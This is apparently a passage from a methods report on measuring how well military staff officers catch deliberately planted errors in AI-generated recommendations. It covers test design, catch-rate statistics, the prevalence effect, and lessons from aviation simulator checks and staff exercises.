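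A pilot test measures how hard each planted error is to find. The tester gives perhaps ten experienced officers from another headquarters the same documents and time that the real reviewers will have. The pilot can also serve as the baseline in which comparable officers know to look for a mistake. The share of officers who find an error determines its difficulty grade, and the tester drops any error that most of them miss. Ten officers are enough only for broad grades, because if eight of them find an error, the true share of comparable officers who would find it could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The pilot may also reveal unintended mistakes in the versions meant to be correct.

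To check realism, the tester can mix planted errors with genuine ones from the log and ask other officers to pick out the planted ones. If they do clearly better than chance, the planted errors are recognizably different from the genuine ones. Asking about specific faults, such as odd phrasing or a wrong layout, also helps. In the 2022 airport study, screeners judged 14% of the images artificial in general, but 24% when they rated particular artefacts.

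Finally, the tester must confirm that the reviewer can get to the evidence. The surest way is to log in with the reviewer's access rights, at the time of day when the recommendation will arrive, and look it up. The repair schedule may be on a network that logistics officers can't open. The reviewer must also know enough to recognize the error. Cole and colleagues excluded one problem from their results because spotting it required knowing a particular statistics program. They dropped others that did not fit the definition of a discrepancy they had given the readers.

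### A worked example

Suppose the software makes the following sound recommendation. Six tankers, each carrying 8,000 litres of diesel, should supply a forward base by the east road. They leave at 05:00, drive 90 kilometres at 30 kilometres per hour and arrive at 08:00. The base uses 12,000 litres a day, so the 48,000 litres will last the four days until the next convoy.

The officer has a map on the same screen and can open the base's daily fuel report and the engineers' repair schedule. The schedule lists a bridge on the east road, 45 kilometres from the depot, as closed from 07:00 to 10:00. This doesn't affect the convoy, which will cross at 06:30. The tester writes three flawed versions of the recommendation.

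| Difficulty | What the tester changes | Check that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The convoy takes the west road, which is also 90 kilometres long | The map shows the only bridge on the west road as destroyed |
| Medium | The base uses 8,000 litres a day, last week's figure, so four tankers with 32,000 litres are enough | Today's fuel report gives 12,000 litres a day, so the fuel would run out after two days and 16 hours |
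| Hard | The convoy leaves at 06:00 and arrives at 09:00 | At 30 kilometres per hour it reaches the east road's bridge at 07:30, half an hour after the closure |

In the medium version, the tester has to change the number of tankers along with the fuel figure. If the recommendation still called for six tankers, it would state that 48,000 litres last four days at 8,000 litres a day, when they would last six days. An officer could then find a mistake by division, without opening the fuel report. In the hard version, the map still shows the bridge as open, so an officer might check the route conscientiously and miss the closure. That counts against the officer only if checking the repair schedule is part of the job.

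No officer should see more than one of the four versions, because an officer who saw two would notice what had changed. Riz à Porta and colleagues took the same precaution in their 2025 study, showing each screener a given bag either with the planted threat or without it. With several convoys and several officers, the tester can rotate the versions so that every officer receives sound recommendations and errors of each grade.

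## How many errors to plant, how often, and how to score the results

Suppose four officers in a planning cell review a combined 400 AI recommendations a week. Over seven and a half weeks they review 3,000, of which 60, or 2%, are planted errors. They stop 45, a catch rate of 75%. With another 60 errors, the rate might have been 70% or 80% by luck alone, and the planting itself may have made the officers more watchful than usual.

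### The precision of a catch rate

To show how far luck could have moved the score, the tester should report a range with it. One good choice is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For a catch rate *p* measured on *n* planted errors, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 45 out of 60, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The cell may be missing one planted error in six, or more than one in three.

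Narrowing the range takes many more errors. If the cell had caught 180 of 240, the interval would still run from 69% to 80%. Comparing two catch rates takes even more. Suppose the officers take a course and then stop 51 of the next 60 planted errors, or 85%. With samples of this size, the ten-point difference could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 75% to 85%, the tester needs about 250 planted errors before the course and another 250 after it.

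Results for a single officer are weaker evidence still. If an officer catches five out of five errors, the Wilson interval for their catch rate runs from 57% to 100%. An officer whose true catch rate is 75% would catch five in a row about 24% of the time, and if all four officers had that rate, there would be a 66% chance that at least one of them caught their first five. A bad run is equally weak evidence, since the same officer would miss three or more out of five about one time in ten.

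Showing that an officer misses fewer than 5% of errors takes a much longer run. An officer who misses exactly 5% catches *n* in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. So the officer needs 59 catches without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement to 93 planted errors.

These calculations treat every planted error as separate evidence. If the tester sends the same flawed convoy plan to all four officers and one of them warns the others, the four catches provide little more evidence than one.

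### Telling officers apart

If a headquarters also wants to know which officers check best, the tester needs a reliable score, one that would be much the same if the officers took the test again. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, repeat the usual advice from test theory that a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but a score with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, should reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

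Longer tests are more reliable. If a test has reliability *r*₁, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability *r*₂ of a test *k* times as long:

*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

Solving for *k* shows how much longer the test has to be:

*k* = *r*₂ (1 − *r*₁) / (*r*₁ (1 − *r*₂))

Suppose that 100 planted errors per officer give a reliability of 0.7, roughly what Buser and colleagues found for planted X-ray images at one airport. Each officer must then receive about 170 planted errors for a reliability of 0.8 (*k* = 1.71) and about 390 for 0.9 (*k* = 3.86). At a planting rate of 2%, an officer who handles 400 recommendations a week receives eight planted errors a week, while each of the four officers who share the cell's 400 weekly recommendations receives two.

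| Reliability | Planted errors per officer | Time at 400 recommendations a week | Time at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | about 170 | 5 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 | about 390 | 11 months | 45 months |

Few officers stay in one post for 45 months, and the software would have changed several times by then. The cell's 60 planted errors come to only 15 per officer, which gives a reliability of about 0.26. The results are useful for assessing the cell as a whole but almost useless for identifying its best checker. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) likewise urges airports to pool results until the sample is large enough before they judge anyone.

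Reliability also depends on how much the officers' true catch rates differ. With 100 planted errors and an average catch rate of 80%, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of four percentage points. If the true catch rates have a standard deviation of six points, reliability is about 0.7. If they have a standard deviation of three points, reliability drops to 0.36, and reaching 0.7 would take more than 400 planted errors. Reliability also drops when the errors are so easy that everyone catches nearly all of them. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

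### Discrimination and bias

A catch rate of 75% could come from good judgement or from a habit of rejecting recommendations. One officer might stop 75% of flawed recommendations and 5% of sound ones, while a more suspicious colleague stops 95% of the flawed ones and 60% of the sound ones.

Signal detection theory separates skill from habit with a simple model. Every recommendation strikes the officer as more or less suspicious. Sound ones vary around one average level of suspicion and flawed ones around a higher level, and the officer stops whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures discrimination and is known as *d*′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold, *c*, measures bias. Both follow from the two rates:

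*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 5% becomes −1.64.

| Officer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 75% | 5% | 0.67 + 1.64 ≈ 2.3 | 0.49 |
| Suspicious | 95% | 60% | 1.64 − 0.25 ≈ 1.4 | −0.95 |

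The suspicious officer catches more errors but is worse at telling them from sound recommendations. If that officer raised the threshold until they flagged only 5% of sound recommendations, the model predicts they would catch just 40% of errors.

A higher *d*′ isn't enough to decide which officer a headquarters should prefer. If four of 400 recommendations contained real errors, the selective officer would stop three of them on average and reject about 20 sound recommendations. The suspicious officer would stop 3.8 and reject about 238. Rejecting 218 more sound recommendations to stop less than one extra error would paralyse most supply desks, but it might be worth it if the recommendations were for air strikes.

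Calculating *d*′ for the cell requires its false-alarm rate. Suppose the tester also followed 60 matched sound recommendations and the cell rejected three of them, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its *d*′ is then 2.3, the same as the selective officer's, but with samples this small the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.0.

Rates of 0% and 100% need an adjustment, because *z* is infinite at both. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a common one, which replaces 0% with 1/(2*N*) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of items behind the rate. Five catches out of five then count as 90%. An officer who judges five flawed and five sound recommendations perfectly therefore gets a *d*′ of 2.6, while one who does the same with 60 of each gets 4.8. These scores reflect the length of the test more than the officers' skill, so they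 aren't comparable.

### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors approvers missed. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this method for software in the early 1970s. Someone secretly adds known bugs to a program before it is tested. If the testers find three quarters of the added bugs, they have probably found about three quarters of the original ones too.

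In the planning cell, suppose the officers also stopped 30 real errors. With a catch rate of 75% on planted errors, the estimates are

real errors in total ≈ 30 / 0.75 = 40

real errors that passed ≈ 40 − 30 = 10

With the Wilson interval for the catch rate, the estimate ranges from about 36 to 48 real errors, of which 6 to 18 passed. The uncertainty is wider than this range because chance also affected how many real errors the officers stopped.

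Someone has to confirm that the 30 were errors. If 40 of the 2,940 ordinary recommendations were flawed and the cell's false-alarm rate was 5%, the officers also rejected about 145 sound ones, so the tester would have to examine all of the roughly 175 rejections to find the 30. Counting the false alarms as errors would raise the estimated number of flawed recommendations from 40 to 233.

The method assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, and its estimate is sensitive to that assumption. Airport screeners probably find many planted threats more easily than real ones, and approvers may also find planted errors easier to catch.

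| Catch rate on real errors | Real errors in total | Real errors that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (planted errors are harder) | 33 | 3 |
| 75% (equally hard) | 40 | 10 |
| 60% (planted errors are easier) | 50 | 20 |
| 50% (planted errors are much easier) | 60 | 30 |

When the mix of planted errors differs from the mix of real ones, it helps to estimate the catch rate for each type separately. Suppose the officers caught 27 of 30 planted errors that contradicted the map and 18 of 30 that required a calculation. If six of the real errors they stopped were of the map type and 24 needed a calculation, the estimated total of real errors is 6/0.9 + 24/0.6, or about 47, of which about 17 passed. The pooled estimate of ten was too low because most of the real errors were of the harder type. This correction can't account for errors the officers could never have detected, such as those where every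 document available to them was wrong, because none of those would be among the 30 they stopped.

Independently checking approved recommendations tests the estimate directly, but it is slow. If ten errors passed, they are scattered among roughly 2,765 approvals, so a random sample of 300 would contain about one, with a one-in-three chance of containing none. Finding four or five in the sample would be strong evidence that the planted errors were too easy to catch.

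### The prevalence effect

The 60 planted errors also raised the share of flawed recommendations the officers reviewed from 1.4% (40 of 2,940) to 3.3% (100 of 3,000). This matters because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005, in a computer task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials. Researchers have since found it in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and tumours, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an experimental paper from 2025. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) also observed it among radiologists in a working clinic.

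The rarity of each kind of target also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A headquarters officer who often sees outdated fuel figures may stay alert to them but still overlook the one plan in a thousand that crosses a forbidden area.

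Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (*d*′) stayed the same. A meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues of 62 comparisons from 29 publications supports this. When targets became rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent" (by 1.8 standard deviations), but *d*′ did not reliably change. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, so the average shift may be too high.

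The change in threshold was about one standard deviation larger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right than in studies without feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A tester should therefore be wary of software that gives officers positive feedback on every correct approval.

Some of these misses may be slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of other objects, with a tool present on 50%, 10% or 2% of trials. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer. Participants without this option missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as they became rarer, while those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Many of the errors came from people who had seen the tool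 but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that later work found people still missed rare targets more often in harder searches, even when they could correct their answers. An undo button is still a simple precaution for an officer who clicks "approve" 400 times a week.

All this evidence concerns pictures, and nobody seems to have measured the effect when people read AI recommendations. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* comes closer, with participants who searched images for target letters using boxes drawn by a mock machine-learning model. The more accurate the model was, the more often they accepted a box that contained the wrong letter. A more accurate model may therefore leave reviewers fewer errors to find but make them more likely to miss each one.

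### What happens when errors become common

A Swedish study of mammograms shows how far a test full of errors can depart from normal work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women who had a diagnosis of breast cancer within two years. Three radiologists, working in pairs, read them without AI and then again at least six weeks later with its help. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer. The table compares their joint decisions with those of the radiologists who had originally screened the same women, when cancer was rare. (The last column is calculated from the other two.)

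| Reading | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 |

The 81% would have been a very poor predictor of performance in ordinary screening. The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold. But a change in threshold alone would not have changed *d*′, which fell by almost half. The drop may have occurred because the study radiologists were different from the original ones and had no earlier images or patient histories to consult.

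The AI brought the threshold back up. Its makers had trained it to flag cancers, and the researchers used a cut-off that matched an average radiologist in normal screening. In their individual readings, the radiologists changed their minds 174 times after seeing its output. In 168 of these cases they withdrew a suspicion, and 57 of those withdrawals were wrong. An officer who approves AI recommendations gets a similar nudge with every item, because a recommendation already implies that the plan is sound.

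Planting errors can also help people catch real ones, and some researchers want to use it for this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with hardly any more false alarms.

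In a second experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, but they didn't examine more of each display. By analogy, if most of the planted errors involved destroyed bridges, officers would learn to check bridges but not fuel figures.

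Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result. They had people search for faint targets that appeared on 4% of images, then added enough images with known targets to raise the share to 44%. They told participants about the additions, because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. Hits and false alarms both tended to be higher than under the usual practice of having two people read every image, with no convincing gain in *d*′. In the first of their two experiments, people also took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, up from 13.5. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

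### Choosing a planting rate

Planting errors at a high rate produces data quickly, but the officers are then working under unusual conditions. Keeping conditions almost normal requires a rate so low that the data may take years to arrive.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. An ideal reviewer, who always weighs a miss and a false alarm in the same way, should raise the threshold as errors become rarer, because more of the alarms would be false. If the share of flawed recommendations falls from *q*₁ to *q*₂, the threshold should rise by

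[ln((1 − *q*₂)/*q*₂) − ln((1 − *q*₁)/*q*₁)] / *d*′

standard deviations. The planning cell had a *d*′ of 2.3 and a catch rate of 75% when 3.3% of recommendations were flawed. The last column below shows what its catch rate would be at other planting rates if the officers adjusted like ideal reviewers.

| Planting rate | Time to plant 60 errors | Flawed share of all recommendations | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
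| None | – | 1.4% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 150 weeks | 1.5% | 62% |
| 0.5% | 30 weeks | 1.9% | 66% |
| 2% | 7.5 weeks | 3.3% | 75% |
| 10% | 1.5 weeks | 11.2% | 89% |

Real officers may adjust more or less than this, or take months to notice the change. But if they behaved this way, the catch rate measured in the test would be 75% for a cell that stops only 61% of errors when nobody is planting any. In another 2,940 ordinary recommendations, about 16 of 40 real errors would pass, instead of the ten expected from Mills's method.

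Hunter and colleagues propose a rate of one in a thousand for reliance drills. That rate would barely disrupt the cell's work, but planting 60 errors would take almost three years. A large organisation can keep the rate low and pool the results of many cells, which would show how well its officers check on average but little about any one of them. A small headquarters has to accept either a wide interval or an inflated catch rate.

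Planting errors in short bursts doesn't avoid the problem. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which Wolfe's group inserted ten blocks of 40 trials, half of them with targets and all with feedback, into 1,000 trials in which targets were rare. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms because the bursts had changed how they treated the ordinary trials in between. Chen and Howe add that such effects wear off within a few dozen trials, so the officers' behaviour during a burst may also be a poor guide to the rest of the month.

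The tester can at least find out whether planting errors has changed the officers' behaviour by comparing how many ordinary recommendations they reject with and without it. In the example, they rejected 175 of 2,940 while the tester was planting errors. If they adjusted like ideal reviewers, they would reject only about 84 of the next 2,940 after the planting stopped, a drop far too large to put down to chance. If rejections stayed near 175, the threshold probably hadn't moved much, and the 75% would be a better guide to ordinary weeks.

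## Scripted failures in flight simulator checks

A simulator lets a tester present several serious errors in an afternoon without a miss harming anyone. In live work, the tester must either space the errors out or accept that they will change how officers behave. Airlines have tested pilots in simulators for decades, and researchers have used the same simulators to measure how much pilots' performance depends on whether they expect a failure.

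### How an examiner tests a crew

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, describes the procedure in *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015), which it lists as active guidance. Designers build a simulated flight from event sets, each with a trigger, some supporting events and possibly a distraction. For example, an oil-pressure warning might come on at 3,000 metres (the trigger), the oil temperature might rise (a supporting event), and air traffic control might change the route (a distraction). Airlines commonly base scenarios on real events from pilots' safety reports, recorded flight data and observations of ordinary flights.

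Designers can also put the error in the paperwork. The FAA's examples include an improper fuel load in the planning documents and wrongly loaded cargo. A crew that finds such a mistake before take-off does much the same job as an officer who finds a wrong fuel figure in a convoy recommendation.

Before the session, the examiner tells the pilots to behave as they would on an ordinary flight, as if the examiner were absent. During it, the examiner talks to them only in the roles the script requires, such as air traffic controller or flight attendant, and gives no unscripted hints. The scenario runs in real time, including stretches when nothing happens. It doesn't stop when the pilots make a mistake, so they have to notice it and deal with the consequences.

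In a graded session, the examiner judges the crew's performance on each event set against success criteria written for that scenario and general ones such as landing safely. The debriefing covers the same criteria. In a training session, the crew leads the debriefing and the instructor mostly asks questions. The FAA observes that crews are often harder on themselves than the instructor would be.

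### Checks, training flights and evidence-based training

How much a pilot has to lose depends on the type of session.

| Session | What the crew flies | After a poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency check | Required manoeuvres and failures | The pilot fails |
| Line-oriented flight training | A full trip with a complete crew | The pilot gets more training |
| Line operational evaluation | A full trip with a complete crew | The pilot fails |
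| Evidence-based training | Scenarios chosen from safety data | The pilot trains the weak skills |

A proficiency check has to be much the same for everyone, which makes it predictable. Line-oriented flight training, which dates from the mid-1970s, is closer to real work. It lasts at least four hours, including the preparation before take-off. The FAA calls it "no-jeopardy" training because nobody passes or fails, which leaves the crew free to try things. But a pilot who performs poorly can't return to normal flying until further training has corrected the problem. The line operational evaluation is a graded test that uses the same kind of simulated flight.

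Evidence-based training, which the International Civil Aviation Organization set out in a 2013 manual, bases pilots' practice on data from accidents, incidents and normal flights. It assesses general skills, such as communication and managing workload, across many situations. According to a review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, airlines are moving towards this kind of training because a modern cockpit can go wrong in too many ways for pilots to rehearse them all. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that checklists of the form "if this happens, do that" can't keep up with the growing number of states an advanced aircraft can be in. AI software that recommends convoys, patrols and drone flights can also fail in more ways than officers could practise.

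### Familiar failures in an unfamiliar form

In 2013 Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a study of whether skill in routine checks carries over to surprises. They tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects*, the pilots faced an aerodynamic stall (a loss of lift when the wing meets the air too steeply), a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each emergency both as they had practised it in training and in circumstances that training doesn't normally include.

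All 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions of the emergencies. When the same emergencies came in a new form, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. The pilots also took longer to respond. In routine drills, Casner said, "people know exactly what's coming and when". Geven added that such drills give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency.

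With 18 successes out of 18, the Wilson interval is 82% to 100%. Testing more pilots would have narrowed the interval, but results on the familiar test would not have predicted results on the unfamiliar one any better. Similarly, approvers who catch every planted error of one familiar kind could still miss unfamiliar errors.

Other simulator studies suggest that pilots can know a procedure and still fail to follow it. In *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, researchers briefed airline pilots on how to recover from a stall and later surprised them with one. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the warning stopped.

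Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) compared stalls that airline pilots expected with stalls that surprised them. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, reports that about three quarters of the pilots followed the recovery procedure in the surprise condition. Kinney notes that the experimenter had also distracted the pilots just before the surprise stall, so surprise may not account for all of the difference between the two conditions.

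Kinney's own experiments tracked the eyes of students and general aviation pilots in a simpler simulator. When an engine failed unexpectedly, the pilots' gaze narrowed to part of the available information. During an unexpected stall, their gaze suggested that they hadn't recognised what was happening. Participants performed worse in the unexpected events, and commercial pilots did not do significantly better than private pilots or students.

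### Practice with unpredictable failures

Varied practice might produce more robust skills than predictable practice. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random. Both groups practised for about half an hour on a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Each pilot flew 14 short runs in which either an engine or the rudder failed.

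The researchers told one group what would fail and how to respond, and repeated the same runs several times. They gave the other group a mix of failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side on which the failure occurred. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong. They took longer to identify some failures during practice, so their practice scores would have made their training look worse.

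The main test combined the practised problems in a new way. The right engine gradually lost power soon after the start of the take-off run, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, the pilots could not keep the aircraft straight if the left engine was at high power. They had to work out for themselves that they should land fast or come down steeply with little power.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight pilots with predictable practice, four lost control in flight and four landed elsewhere. When the aircraft slowed to 80 knots, pilots with varied practice had set the good engine to 19% of full throttle on average, against 56% in the other group. The lower setting supports the view that the pilots with varied practice understood the problem better.

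The difference is large, but the study was small. The test came soon after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasts. The advantage probably didn't come from general calmness or flying skill, because the groups performed similarly in a landing exercise and when surprised by a different fault.

### Indications that are wrong but plausible

That fault is the closest parallel to a planted error in an AI recommendation. From lift-off, the displayed speed fell behind the true speed by one knot every second. The pilots got no warning of a failure, but they could detect it by comparing the displayed speed with the aircraft's pitch, rate of climb, ground speed or handling. Of the 19 pilots with usable results, 18 identified the fault, after just over two minutes on average. If the drift continued at the same rate, the displayed speed was by then more than 100 knots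 too low, when the aircraft was supposed to fly at 130 knots.

An error that grows in this way lets the tester record how large it was when the officer noticed it, not just whether the officer caught it. In a simulated headquarters, the software could keep using an old figure for a base's fuel consumption while the real figure rose by 500 litres a day. An officer who noticed the gap at 1,000 litres would be checking more closely than one who noticed it at 5,000.

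Researchers have also tested how crews respond to false warnings. Some used a false engine-fire alert, and Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training*, used a false stall alarm. They trained 40 airline pilots to recover from stalls. One group flew the aircraft into each stall themselves, while the other began with the simulator paused at the moment they had to act. The researchers then showed the pilots six situations, some with a real stall and some with a false alarm, and asked which was which. The pilots who had flown into the stalls tended to answer better, though the evidence was only suggestive. They also felt more time pressure when a real stall surprised them. The researchers recommend that pilots practise both flying into stalls themselves and recovering from unknown, surprising situations, without starting either exercise from a pause.

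For AI approval, the equivalent of the six situations is a set of flawed and sound recommendations that look equally suspicious.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, found that a false alarm can distract pilots from other work. They put 26 professional pilots through eight short flights, two of which were normal. The pilots also heard a series of numbers and had to click once for odd and twice for even. In one flight, a bird strike set off a continuous false stall alarm. The alarm required no action, but it seemed to slow the pilots' clicks about as much as failures that they had to correct by hand. Across the flights, pilots clicked more slowly when they felt more startled, by 49 milliseconds for each point on a five-point scale. Surprise had no clear effect once the researchers accounted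 for startle and for differences between flights and pilots.

Because the number task accompanied every failure, it could have given the failures away. The researchers therefore added extra rounds of numbers when nothing failed. For the same reason, a tester has to question officers about ordinary recommendations as well as planted errors.

### Writing a script for an officer

A headquarters could adapt the FAA's event set to a convoy recommendation.

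| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | At 10:20 the software recommends a route based on Monday's bridge report |
| Supporting event | Tuesday's report, which lists the bridge as destroyed, is already in the officer's inbox |
| Distraction | At 10:22 the commander's office phones about another convoy |
| Checking criterion | The officer reads Tuesday's report and notes that the bridge is down |
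| Outcome criterion | The officer stops or reroutes the convoy before the order goes out at 11:00 |

Grading the check separately from the outcome matters because people can get a good result after a poor check. Kinney reports that the surprised pilots in the 2017 stall experiment avoided any major loss of height, even though some departed from the procedure. Poor checking can still contribute to accidents. Kathy Abbott told the Flight Safety Foundation that a working group had found cross-verification errors in more than half of the accidents it selected for study.

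The outcome criterion should allow for more than one good answer. The FAA says that many scenarios have no single correct solution, since one crew may divert to a different airport while another sensibly continues. An officer might likewise reroute the convoy, delay it or send the supplies by air. The script should list the acceptable decisions so that the examiner doesn't have to improvise.

Varying the script makes the test more realistic but can make it less fair. The FAA wants every pilot who takes a graded scenario to have the same experience, because a change in the examiner's delivery could help or hinder them. But it also says that no pilot should normally see the same scenario twice. A headquarters can meet both requirements by preparing several scripts of similar difficulty, checking them in a trial run and delivering each one exactly as written. One script might involve an outdated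 bridge report, another a mix-up between two villages, and a third a missing warning about an enemy patrol.

### What an announced test leaves out

Even an unfamiliar failure can't fully surprise a pilot who expects one. The FAA describes many pilots in simulators as "hypervigilant" in their search for cues, because they fully expect an event that would surprise them on a normal flight. A researcher told Inside Science that pilots can often guess what is coming from the pattern of the session. Stretches of normal flight between failures make guessing harder, but pilots still expect a failure at some point.

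The simulator also removes the danger. Chen and colleagues think their pilots were probably less startled than they would have been in a real emergency because they knew they were in no danger. Officers in a simulated headquarters may likewise be calmer than they would be with lives at stake, but they may also check more carefully than usual because they expect errors. These effects could move the catch rate in opposite directions, and the tester can't assume they cancel out.

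A failed test is more informative than a pass. If an officer who expects errors, has enough time and can open the right report still misses the destroyed bridge, the officer probably has a problem with skill or method. If the officer catches it, headquarters knows that the officer can make the check, but not whether the officer does so on a busy day with 80 recommendations to approve.

Simulator sessions also produce few scores for each person. Suppose an officer takes two sessions a year with five planted errors in each. It would take ten years to collect the 100 errors that gave a reliability of about 0.7 in the airport example. Planting 50 errors in each session would be faster, but it would make errors far more common than in normal work.

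The FAA also tells airlines to update scenarios at least once a year, because training loses value when pilots become familiar with them. Similarly, an officer who has heard about the bridge from a colleague may go straight to the engineers' report and get full marks for checking.

### Observing ordinary flights

Airlines use line operations safety audits to find out what pilots do when nobody has scripted a failure. A trained observer sits behind the crew on scheduled flights and records the conditions and the crew's errors and performance. The observations are confidential, and the pilots can't fail the audit. They know they are being watched, but the observer doesn't introduce any problems for them to handle.

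These audits find errors that don't appear in accident records. Observers recorded a manual handling error, such as a wrong control input, on about 25% of flights, according to figures Abbott gave the Flight Safety Foundation. Such errors appeared in fewer than 10% of voluntary reports, 30% of major incidents and slightly more than 60% of accidents. Pilots presumably don't notice many of their small mistakes, or don't report them.

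Comparing observed flights with accidents also gives a rough idea of how much an error matters. The odds of a handling error were 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 in the accidents and 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 on the observed flights. If observers and accident investigators counted the same kinds of error, a flight with a handling error would be about 4.5 times as likely to end in an accident as one without. They probably counted somewhat differently, since investigators look for errors that contributed to the crash.

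An observer in a headquarters could record how often officers open the latest report, what they skip when they are busy, and whether they question the software at all. Serious errors would be harder to study. In the planning cell, about 1.4% of ordinary recommendations were flawed. An observer watching an officer approve 80 a day would see about one flawed recommendation a day and need about 55 working days to see 60. The observer would also have to recognise each one without knowing in advance which recommendations were flawed.

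Observation can still improve the scripts, as it does in aviation. If observers notice that officers stop opening the repair schedule late in the afternoon, the next simulator session can include a bridge closure at 16:30.

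## Scripted errors in military staff exercises

In a staff exercise, officers do their normal jobs in a fictional war. The exercise tests a whole headquarters, including its entire approval chain, while a simulator check usually tests one pilot or crew.

### How a staff exercise runs

Planners first set objectives, such as practising how the staff chooses targets. They then write a story and break it into a timed list of events. US forces call this list the master scenario events list, and NATO calls its version the main events list/main incidents list. An inject is anything on the list that controllers deliver to the players, such as a phone call, an intelligence report or a news broadcast.

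Preparing a complex exercise can take two years under NATO's *Collective Training and Exercise* (2023), the directive for all the alliance's exercises from 2025 onwards. More than 400 outsiders helped to script a single exercise, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *The Main Events List/Main Incidents List Scripting Workshop for STEADFAST JUPITER 2023* (2023). Sometimes the writers work for the headquarters being trained. In May 2026, a NATO corps headquarters in Thessaloniki spent five days developing incidents for an exercise of its own staff, according to NRDC-GR's *Main Event List / Main Incident List Incident Development Workshop* (2026).

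A control group runs the exercise under an exercise director. The Three Swords' *JWC Core Functions* (2023) calls this group the "nerve centre". The group releases the injects and plays everyone outside the headquarters, including the enemy, the units that receive its orders, and journalists. Observers watch the staff work, and everyone meets afterwards to review what happened.

### Inserting a flawed AI recommendation

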